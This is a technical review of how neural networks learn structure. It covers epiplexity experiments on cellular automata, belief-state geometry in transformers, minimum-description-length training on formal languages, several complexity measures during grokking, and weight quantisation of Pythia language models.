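Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps invert every value an even number of times, so the final row is the first one shifted by 48 places. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn to predict some of their effects. The networks learned nothing from rule 30, even though its formula is as short as rule 54's.

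These figures depend more on the choice of transformers than the definition implies. Applying rule 30 directly takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, or about five billion for the whole data set if each cell is one token. Even the smallest network needs several hundred billion operations to process the same data. A short program can therefore predict every row perfectly within the time limit. Under the definition, all three rules would then have a time-bounded entropy of zero and an epiplexity of perhaps a few hundred bits.

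The measured values apply to a narrower observer, a transformer trained by gradient descent to give the final row without writing out the rows in between. Finzi and colleagues mention this option in a footnote, which limits the permitted models to those that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. They also list the choice of architecture and optimiser among their sources of error, and expect most such errors to leave the results qualitatively unchanged. For rule 30, however, the error makes up nearly all of the measured entropy. The experiment is still informative about the narrower observer, because networks of the same kind learned very different amounts of structure from three eight-bit rules.

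Rules of equal length can also differ in how the amount of data affects learning. Under rule 90, a cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, so in a random row neither neighbour alone gives any information about the result. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that the time networks need to learn rule 110 levels off as the training set grows, but that the time for rule 90 does not.

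### Predicting what the generator never had to work out

The order in which an observer receives two pieces of data does not change their total entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant, but it can make a difference for a network. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30 in both directions. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but the loss stayed above the minimum when they predicted the earlier row from the later one.

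They repeated the comparison with records of chess games. In one version, each record gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to predict the moves that led to it. At small computing budgets the two versions hardly differed, but at larger ones the second had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks trained on the second version solved chess puzzles about as well as those trained on the first, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

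A generator may also use information that it then leaves out of the data. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the murderer's name. Finzi and colleagues built two tasks on this pattern, which they call induction. A program draws random values Z, hides h of them, and outputs the rest, along with the result of applying a known function to all of Z.

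In the harder task, Z was a row of 32 cells with h of them hidden, where h ranged from 0 to 5, and the function was four steps of rule 30. The loss settled at the theoretical minimum of h bits per row, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This fits a method that runs all 2^h possible starting rows through the rule and drops those that disagree with the cells seen so far. Epiplexity rose with h, although the generator only applies the rule and hides a few cells.

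The easier task used random sequences of eight symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each example began with a table of these probabilities, with the entries for h symbols missing, and continued with a sequence generated from the complete table. A network can look up every probability when h is 0, but when h is 8 it has to estimate them all from what followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. For h between 1 and 7, the best predictor looks up the probabilities that are in the table and estimates the rest.

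In these intermediate cases, the loss fell to the level that requires both methods, and the networks learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them. Epiplexity was higher than for h = 0 or h = 8. The program that generated the data never estimates anything from a sequence, so the networks learned a method that the program doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues infer the methods from the losses. This evidence is strong in the easier task, where neither method alone reaches the measured loss, but weaker in the harder task, where other methods might need similar amounts of computation.

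The researchers conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated them, even for an observer with more time than that program. An observer with unlimited time would find no such gap, because it could try every possible set of hidden values.

### When more computation makes the data simpler

The rule of Conway's Game of Life can be written in a few lines, and an observer with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying it repeatedly. An observer with less time can still predict better than chance after learning which patterns stay put, which ones travel and what happens when they collide. A catalogue of these patterns is longer than the rule but quicker to use.

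Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. Let Φ be one step of a system with n cells, Φᵏ the result of k steps, and T₁ and T₂ two time limits, of which T₂ grows faster with n. The system is epiplexity-emergent if, for some choice of k,

S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) stays bounded, and

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) grows without limit

as n increases. So both observers need about equally long models for a single step, but the one with less time needs an ever longer model for many steps. The bigger the board, the more patterns are worth including in the catalogue. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

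The experiment used 64 steps of rule 54 and two kinds of transformer. The direct kind predicted the final row immediately, while the looped kind wrote out intermediate rows first. The best looped version used 16 stages of four steps each. With two, four or eight stages, looping had no advantage over direct prediction. The calculation included the bits and time that the looped networks used for the intermediate rows.

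At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain budget, the looped networks did better. Total code length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

Finzi and colleagues didn't look inside the direct networks for travelling patterns, so the catalogue is an interpretation of the code lengths. They also trained the looped networks on intermediate rows calculated with the rule, so the training data supplied part of the short solution. For natural data, they expect epiplexity to rise with computation at any realistic budget, because a simple underlying program, such as a simulation of physics, would be far too slow to use.

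### How far to trust the estimates

The prequential estimate of epiplexity, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level, is typically several times larger than the other estimate, the requential code length. Finzi and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the prequential estimate approximates a requential code with a single, fixed teacher. Such a teacher predicts much better than the student for most of the training, which makes the code longer. The two estimates mostly rank similar tasks in the same order on their data sets, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this need not hold elsewhere and recommend the prequential estimate only for rough comparisons. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the prequential estimate also assumes that the network sees each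 example once. It therefore isn't suited to training runs that repeat a small data set.

The theory guarantees very little structure. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sequence of random data sets has an epiplexity of at least a constant times log n. For a data set of 10¹² bits, log₂ n is only 40. The proof uses data that look random to anyone without a secret key. It excludes only models up to about the logarithm of the key's length, although one would expect a good model to contain the whole key. It also shows that suitable keys exist without identifying one. Only measurement therefore supports the larger figures in the experiments.

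Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. Papers also define the time limit differently. Finzi and colleagues use one limit for training and prediction together, whereas *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of parameters and the computation at prediction time. Epiplexity figures can't be compared without these details.

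Finzi and colleagues also argue that data with high epiplexity prepare a network better for unfamiliar tasks. Su and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, call this claim largely untested. They trained a small language model on each of five collections of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between a collection's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tasks (p = 0.05). With only five collections, this is suggestive at best. When they chose training data to raise epiplexity, the average score was 39.5 per cent, against 39.4 per cent for the best earlier selection method. With a model about ten times larger, the scores were 43.3 and 42.8 per cent.

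### Hidden states and beliefs

Epiplexity measures the length of a predictor. An older theory, computational mechanics, asks how much a predictor has to remember. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time the process spends in state s. Coin tosses have a single causal state and a complexity of zero. A process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit has three equally common states, one for each position in the pattern, so its complexity is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

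A small generator can have a very large number of causal states. Take a machine with three hidden states that emits one letter at each step. In each state it emits its own letter, A, B or C, with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.15. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.1 each. An observer sees only the letters and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting letter x and moving from one state to another, the new belief is

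η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Each state starts with a probability of one third, and reading an A raises the first state's probability to 0.59. A second A raises it to 0.71 and a third to 0.74. With more As, the probability approaches about 0.754 but never reaches it, so every further A produces a new belief. Other sequences produce other beliefs. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Applying the three maps repeatedly in every order gives an infinite set of points, often a fractal. Such a process has infinite statistical complexity over endless sequences, although a few probabilities describe the generator completely.

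In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these beliefs inside a transformer. They trained it to predict the next token of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and a fractal set of beliefs. They then recorded the residual stream, which at each position is a list of 64 numbers that every layer adds its output to. They calculated the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the 64 numbers. When plotted, the regression's predictions closely resembled the expected fractal.

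A regression can produce a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already largely determine the belief, so a network could show the fractal without representing anything about the future beyond the next token. In another process, RRXOR, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. RRXOR emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. The next token is equally uncertain before the first bit and before the second, but the observer's position in the pattern is different. An observer who doesn't know where the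 pattern began has 36 possible beliefs, many of them partial.

The transformer trained on RRXOR represented these beliefs distinctly. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, whereas distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31 per cent. The whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all layers. They suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that do not affect next-token probabilities.

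This is direct evidence that a network can learn more than a copy of its generator, since the generator has access to its own state and doesn't need to infer it. The network's mechanism may still have a short description, because the formula for updating beliefs fits on one line and needs only the generator's table of probabilities, even when the number of beliefs is infinite. Unlike statistical complexity, which measures memory, epiplexity measures the length of the program that manages it.

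Shai and colleagues didn't identify the computation that updates the beliefs. Their generators had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They note that the beliefs relevant to natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. Keenan Pepper later found the same linear arrangement in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward. But Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Training therefore tends to produce the linear arrangement even though the task doesn't require it.

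### Formal languages with exact solutions

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a grammar, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If the grammar also assigns probabilities, the best possible prediction for every next symbol is known, and for small grammars, a network that makes these predictions is also known. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used such networks to test whether training would preserve an exact solution. They collected "golden networks", recurrent networks that solve six languages perfectly, and started training from them.

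They compared four objectives. One was the loss alone, with a ceiling on network size. Two added the usual penalties on large weights, either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). The fourth was a two-part code, which adds the network's description length |H| to the loss. To calculate |H|, they encoded the units, the connections and the weights, with each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a short code, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a longer one because it has to be written as 1,117/50,000. L1 and L2 would penalise 1/10 more heavily.

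A description length written this way changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. In the table, "gap" is the percentage by which the selected network's test loss differed from the theoretical optimum. The test set contained all strings up to a certain length. Dyck-1 consists of correctly nested parentheses, and Dyck-2 adds square brackets.

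| Language | \|H\| of golden network | \|H\| after two-part objective | Gap, two-part | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal number | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
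| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The two-part objective gave the smallest gap for every language. Networks trained with the other objectives learned chance patterns in the training strings. Their losses on those strings fell below the true grammar's loss, and in most cases their losses on the test strings rose.

But the two-part objective didn't always keep the exact solution. For the fragment of English, the selected network gave zero probability to at least one symbol that can occur. It was selected because, on this amount of data, its total code length is more than 450 bits shorter than the golden network's. The selected network takes 414 bits to encode and the training data another 2,232, for a total of 2,646. For the golden network, the figures are 870 and 2,233, for a total of 3,103. A larger training set that included the missing case would heavily penalize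 the selected network.

The two-part objective's advantage was also smaller when the architecture was fixed and the algorithm could change only weights and biases. For the languages of a's and b's and of a's, b's and c's, every objective then came within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. The differences remained large for Dyck-2, where L2 ended 11.2 per cent above the optimum and the two-part objective 0.0 per cent, and for the fragment of English, where L2 ended 39.3 per cent above and the two-part objective 0.8 per cent.

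In a last experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained three of the golden networks by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty. All three drifted away from the exact solution, though often only slightly. With no penalty, the network for a's and b's ended 0.2 per cent above the optimum, but its approximate description length grew from 274 to 5,524 bits because gradient descent had replaced simple fractions with long decimals that do almost the same thing. A code that allowed coarse rounding would show much less growth. The result is compatible with Musat's theorem linking weight norm to Kolmogorov complexity, because the theorem requires all weights to be multiples of a fixed step, so they cannot store information in their later decimals.

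No gradient-descent run used the two-part objective, so these experiments show which solutions score best on it, but not that ordinary training could find them. Epiplexity is also hard to use as a training target. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither the prequential nor the requential code gives gradient descent a per-batch signal that takes little compute to calculate. Starting from a perfect network also avoids the hardest part of the search. In earlier work by Nur Lan and colleagues with the same kind of objective, recurrent networks learned several formal languages perfectly, but the search failed on Dyck-2.

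## Experiments on networks that move from memorising to a rule

Abudy and colleagues gave their networks an exact solution and tested whether training would keep it. Some networks find such a solution on their own, but they fit every training example early on, do badly on new examples for a long time, and only then learn the rule, fairly quickly. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for small transformers on arithmetic tasks and named it grokking. During the delay, the network's answers to the training examples hardly change, so any change in its complexity must come from its mechanism or from its answers to other inputs.

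### Memorising 3,830 sums

Nanda and colleagues trained their modulo-113 network on roughly 3,830 pairs of numbers. Storing the answers to these pairs outright would take about 26,000 bits, more than fifty times the length of the rule. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

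The delay between memorising and generalising depends on the amount of data. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 20 or 30 per cent of the pairs learned the rule at once, while those trained on 5 or 10 per cent memorised their examples and never generalised. In five-digit addition, a network given new examples at every step showed no delay, but one restricted to 700 examples did. Grokking therefore requires a data set small enough to memorise first but large enough for training to favour the rule eventually.

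### Addition with waves

The trained network adds by rotation. For each number a, its first layer holds the values cos(wa) and sin(wa) at five frequencies w = 2πk/113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and hidden units combine the values for a and b according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

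The last layer uses these to calculate the clock method's score, cos(w(a + b − c)), for each candidate answer c. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 differs from the correct one by 112/113 of a full turn, so it scores 0.998 instead of 1. If all five frequencies are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

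Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in the network. The hidden layer passes on a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, ten directions in all. Removing everything except these ten directions halved the loss, while removing only these ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing.

They then used the five frequencies to follow the mechanism through training with two measures. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only these frequencies in the network's scores, and the excluded loss by removing them and testing the network on its training pairs. Removing a few frequencies should do little harm to memorised answers, which are spread over many, but a lot of harm to the rule.

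Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data and did not use the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was already using the rule for more and more of its training answers. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

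So the mechanism changed gradually for thousands of epochs before the network's accuracy on new pairs reflected the change. However, both measures require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

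### Compressing the weights

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, developed a measure that doesn't require knowledge of the final mechanism. They adapted the method of the coffee automaton, which blurs a picture before compressing it. For a network, they let the loss determine which details can go. A simplified copy is acceptable if its loss differs from the original's by less than a tolerance ε. The procedure has three steps:

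1. Replace each weight matrix by a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest directions. A matrix of 128 × 512 weights has 65,536 entries, but ten directions take only about 6,400 numbers.
2. Round all the numbers to multiples of a step Δ.
3. If the loss is still within the tolerance, compress the result with bzip2, a file-compression program.

A search over ranks and step sizes finds the smallest file, and the size of that file is an upper limit on the complexity of the simplified copy.

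DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random seeds. The networks saw 20 per cent of the pairs for addition and multiplication and 30 per cent for the other two operations. In regularised networks, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without regularisation memorised the examples but never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. The main results use ε = 1, a loose tolerance given that guessing gives a loss of 4.73, but the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

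They also proposed a regulariser with three parts. One is ordinary weight decay. Another adds random noise to the weights during training, which prevents the network from storing information in fine details. The third penalises the spectral entropy of each matrix,

H = −Σ σᵢ log σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the strengths of the matrix's directions, scaled to add up to 1. The effective number of directions is e^H, so a matrix with four equally strong directions scores 4, and a matrix with a single one scores 1. Networks trained with all three parts grokked and compressed better than networks trained with weight decay alone. The comparison favours the regulariser, though, because it rewards the low rank that the compression procedure exploits.

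The measured sizes are far larger than the length of the rule. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. Their one-layer networks have the same dimensions as the network of Nanda and colleagues, whose weights take 7.3 million bits. If bzip2 alone hardly shrinks such weights, the better method would compress them to very roughly 200,000 bits. Storing the answers to the 2,554 training pairs for addition would take only about 17,400 bits.

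A generalisation bound that they calculate from the compressed sizes leads to the same conclusion. With high probability, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus

√((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the network's complexity, n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. For 2,554 examples, this term is below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100, and no network came low enough for the bound to say anything useful. The curves therefore show a loose upper limit rising and falling, and they don't show how many bits the mechanism needs.

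The result also depends on how good the compression is. With bzip2 alone, the curve was almost flat. Rounding without the low-rank step gave limits about twice as high and did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve can therefore mean that the compressor is too weak to detect a change.

### Counting linear pieces

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) measures how far a network departs from a single linear function. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each, so the number of regions is one measure of its complexity. The paper's measure, the linear mapping number, extends this idea to networks with smooth activation functions.

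For two examples i and j, they move in a straight line from one to the other and record the network's outputs along the way. The connectivity L_ij is the average squared correlation between position on the line and output. It is 1 if all the outputs change linearly and close to 0 if they curve back on themselves. The eigenvalues of the table of all L_ij, in absolute value and scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities, and

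linear mapping number = 2^S, where S is the entropy of these probabilities.

If the examples form three equal groups, with perfect connectivity within each group and none between groups, the three non-zero eigenvalues are equal and the result is 3.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining rearrangements of four objects, and on the XOR of five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, their complexity measure fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, roughly in proportion to the test loss. The relation between the weight norm and the test loss was much less regular. On modular addition, however, only the first hidden layer showed this gradual change, while the values for the embeddings and the second hidden layer soon levelled off.

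On the XOR task, complexity rose again after the network had generalised, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can treat each of the five digits as three cases, because 0 XOR 1 equals 1 XOR 0, or as four separate cases, giving 15 or 20 in total. They didn't examine the mechanism to check this, but the example shows that a network can become more complex by this measure without losing the rule.

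### Why the measures disagree about memorisation

The block decomposition method (BDM) detects patterns in the weights directly. It cuts each weight matrix into 4 × 4 blocks and gives each distinct block a complexity based on how often small, randomly chosen programs produce it. A block that occurs n times adds its complexity to the total once, plus log₂ n.

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied BDM to a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They first sorted each layer's weights by value into four classes of equal size, so that merely shrinking all the weights would not change the score. Complexity was high while the network memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, skipping the attention heads in the network's middle layers barely reduced its accuracy.

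In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues trained networks with two-valued weights to recognise handwritten digits. They stopped training before the networks overfitted, so the experiment did not involve grokking. BDM fell along with the training loss. Over 200 runs of a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, its correlation with the loss was about 0.91, compared with about 0.72 for the entropy of the blocks. When they replaced the images and labels with random ones, the correlation was still about 0.75 for BDM and slightly higher for entropy.

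In that last test, the network could only memorise, yet its measured complexity fell. DeMoss and colleagues found that complexity rises during memorisation.

| Measure | Before training | While memorising | Between memorising and generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size after coarse-graining | below its peak | rises | falls |
| Linear mapping number | low | rises | falls steadily |
| BDM, 48-layer transformer | high | stays high | falls sharply |
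| BDM, two-valued weights | high | falls | not tested |

The disagreement comes from how the measures treat random starting weights. An untrained network performs at chance, and a copy with almost all its detail removed performs about as well as the original, so its coarse-grained file is small. BDM counts every irregularity in the weights, including those that don't affect the answers, so an untrained network scores high and almost any orderly change lowers the score. The coarse-grained figure is more relevant to the complexity of a mechanism because it leaves out what the network doesn't use.

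If the rule is the simpler solution, the LLC, which is based on the volume of good weights, should also be lower for the rule than for memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues examine this in a separate model, simplified so that the LLC can be calculated exactly. They show that the theory can produce grokking. Comparing the timing of the LLC's changes with that of the other measures would require an LLC curve for the transformer itself.

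### Competition between circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why a network would give up a solution that already fits its training data. They use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that computes scores from inputs. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller weight norm. Once all training answers are correct, larger scores still lower the loss by making the answers more confident, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Training can then reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

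On this account, grokking requires a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables as the circuits, each with an adjustable strength. Generalisation was delayed when all these conditions were met. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

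The account also explains why the amount of data matters. Each additional example increases the norm needed for memorising, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and compared them with networks that had learned addition modulo 113. As the number of examples grew, the norm needed for a given score rose in the memorising networks but not in the others.

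There should then be a critical number of examples at which the two circuits need the same norm. Varma and colleagues estimate this number at somewhat below 1,500. Storing the answers to 1,500 examples takes about 10,000 bits. In Python, the rule would already be shorter than a list of 71 answers. The norm that a transformer needs for a solution is therefore a poor guide to the solution's length in an ordinary programming language.

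The critical size led to predictions of two effects that the researchers believed nobody had reported before. The first, ungrokking, occurs when networks that have learned the rule from the full table continue training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, their accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero. The threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay changes the penalty on both circuits alike. The second, semi-grokking, occurs when the circuits are so evenly matched that the network ends up with a mixture of the two. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it.

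### Whether falling complexity causes generalisation

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their experiments don't establish this, because regularisation could cause both the fall in complexity and the generalisation. Ungrokking also shows that moving to a more efficient solution is not enough for a network to generalise. According to Varma and colleagues, a network that trains on very few examples abandons the rule and stops generalising because memorising has become more efficient. Generalisation therefore depends on whether the most efficient solution that fits the data is also the correct one.

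*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) uses a small model to show the role weight decay can play. The model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is meant to learn to add three numbers from one training example, in which all inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example. Training first reaches one such combination, perhaps (3, 0, 0). Weight decay then moves the weights along the set of perfect fits to the combination with the smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), which is the rule for addition. But if the intended rule had been "three times the first number", the same example would have led to the same weights, and the model would have been wrong on new inputs.

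Weight decay matters in many experiments. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights could not. Sager and colleagues found that networks trained with the Adam optimiser learned addition modulo 31 at all weight decay strengths from 0.0001 to 0.003, but did not learn it within 15,000 epochs without weight decay. They also measured the norm of the part of the weights that, to a first approximation, has no effect on the outputs. At the end of training, this norm was smaller in every set-up that had grokked than in every set-up that had only memorised, but early in training no common threshold separated the two groups.

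Other results seem to suggest that generalisation begins at a fixed norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five networks of the same width and found similar norms at grokking, with a spread of 14.5 per cent around the average. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a narrower range for addition modulo 59. The norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the network trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the pairs.

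Truong and colleagues then tested whether the network needs to reach this value. After every training step, they rescaled the weights to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking, between 0.85 and 1.15. The networks grokked at every multiple, but took longer when the norm was higher. The time to grok grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the multiple, so raising the multiple by 0.1 roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm.

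Truong and colleagues ran the most direct causal test of the weight norm, using networks with the same starting weights and data that differed only in the level at which the norm was held. A network can grok while its norm stays constant, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but the size of the norm strongly affects when grokking happens. Layer normalisation altered this effect, because it separates the size of the weights from the size of the outputs, and the delay only partly carried over to a different task, sparse parity.

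Networks can even grok while the norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. These networks learned from the outputs of a teacher network, which may have supplied some of the guidance that weight decay gives elsewhere. Truong and colleagues cite a similar finding by Satvik Golechha for images and film reviews. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), networks without weight decay learned modular addition and concentrated on a few frequencies, much like the network of Nanda and colleagues. The paper calls this comparison very superficial, but the similarity suggests that the wave mechanism doesn't depend on weight decay to remove the memorised solution.

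The same paper describes another effect of weight decay, unrelated to whether the solution is simple. In networks with very large weights, rounding errors in calculating the loss can stop learning. Weight decay shrinks the weights until learning can resume. In such cases, the fall in the weight norm lets training continue but doesn't by itself explain why the network finds the rule.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a simple network that first fits its data and then, under slight weight decay, slowly approaches the solution with the smallest norm. Much smaller starting weights would lead the network to the same solution without any decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay, and they suspect that gradient descent itself, like weight decay, tends to favour efficient circuits.

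None of these counterexamples shows that generalisation can occur without a fall in description length. Doubling every weight doubles the norm, but if the rounding step doubles too, the rounded weights form the same list of whole numbers and compress to the same size. A network's norm could therefore rise while its mechanism became simpler. Testing this would require applying the compression procedure of DeMoss and colleagues to networks that grok with a constant or rising norm. If their compressed size also fell before they generalised, that would strengthen the case that simplification causes generalisation. Settling the question would still require an experiment that changed the complexity and left the rest of the training alone.

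## Measurements on trained language models

English text has no known generating rule to compare a language model with, but researchers can measure how coarsely they can round the model's weights, how long a message must be to rebuild the model, and how much random data it can store. They can also measure how many bits it takes to change a finished model's behaviour.

### Rounding the weights of Pythia models

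Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the LLC correlates with the precision that a language model's weights need. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models were all trained on the same text in the same order, with copies of their weights (checkpoints) saved at many stages of training.

They compressed the models by quantisation, which rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. For n_q levels there are n_q − 1 values, which run from −m to m and include zero. With n_q = 8 and m = 0.3, the values are −0.3, −0.2 and so on up to 0.3. Weights outside this range become −m or m, whichever is nearer. Each weight counts as log₂ n_q bits, which is three bits in this example. A smaller m makes the steps finer but cuts off more of the large weights, so for every n_q they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss.

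The measure of compressibility was the smallest n_q at which rounding raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance was chosen because the curves of loss against n_q bend sharply at about that point, and other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape. If the loss is in nats (natural-logarithm units), as is usual, a rise of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by 39 per cent. The rounded models were therefore noticeably worse than the originals.

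The number of levels that a model needed and its estimated LLC both rose during training. For each model, a straight line relating the two over a range of checkpoints had an R² (the share of variation explained by the line) of about 0.98 or more. In the grokking experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, compressed size fell once the network began to generalise. By contrast, the Pythia models became harder to compress over most of the training that the test covered, presumably because they kept learning from new text.

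It is less clear what the straight lines confirm. In the formula they are meant to test, the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, is linear in the LLC. According to the captions and the description of the results, the graphs show n_q itself, but the introduction refers to compressibility in bits. A linear relationship between n_q and the LLC would strictly contradict the formula, under which n_q grows exponentially. But fits of this quality can hardly distinguish a linear relationship from an exponential one. If n_q triples along an exact exponential curve, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the curve still has an R² of 0.98.

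The fits also leave out part of the data. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and dropped later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable there. For the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, they also dropped step 90,000, where their quantisation procedure failed. They excluded some of the remaining checkpoints, drawn as transparent points, from the fits and gave no rule for choosing them. The R² therefore describes the straight stretches of the curves. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will also correlate, and the researchers acknowledge that the graphs look much the same with the training step in place of the LLC. A stricter test would compare models that differ in LLC after equally long training.

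Other ways of compressing the models gave weaker support:

- When they set m to the largest weight instead of searching for the best value, the straight lines fitted less well.
- When they replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training.
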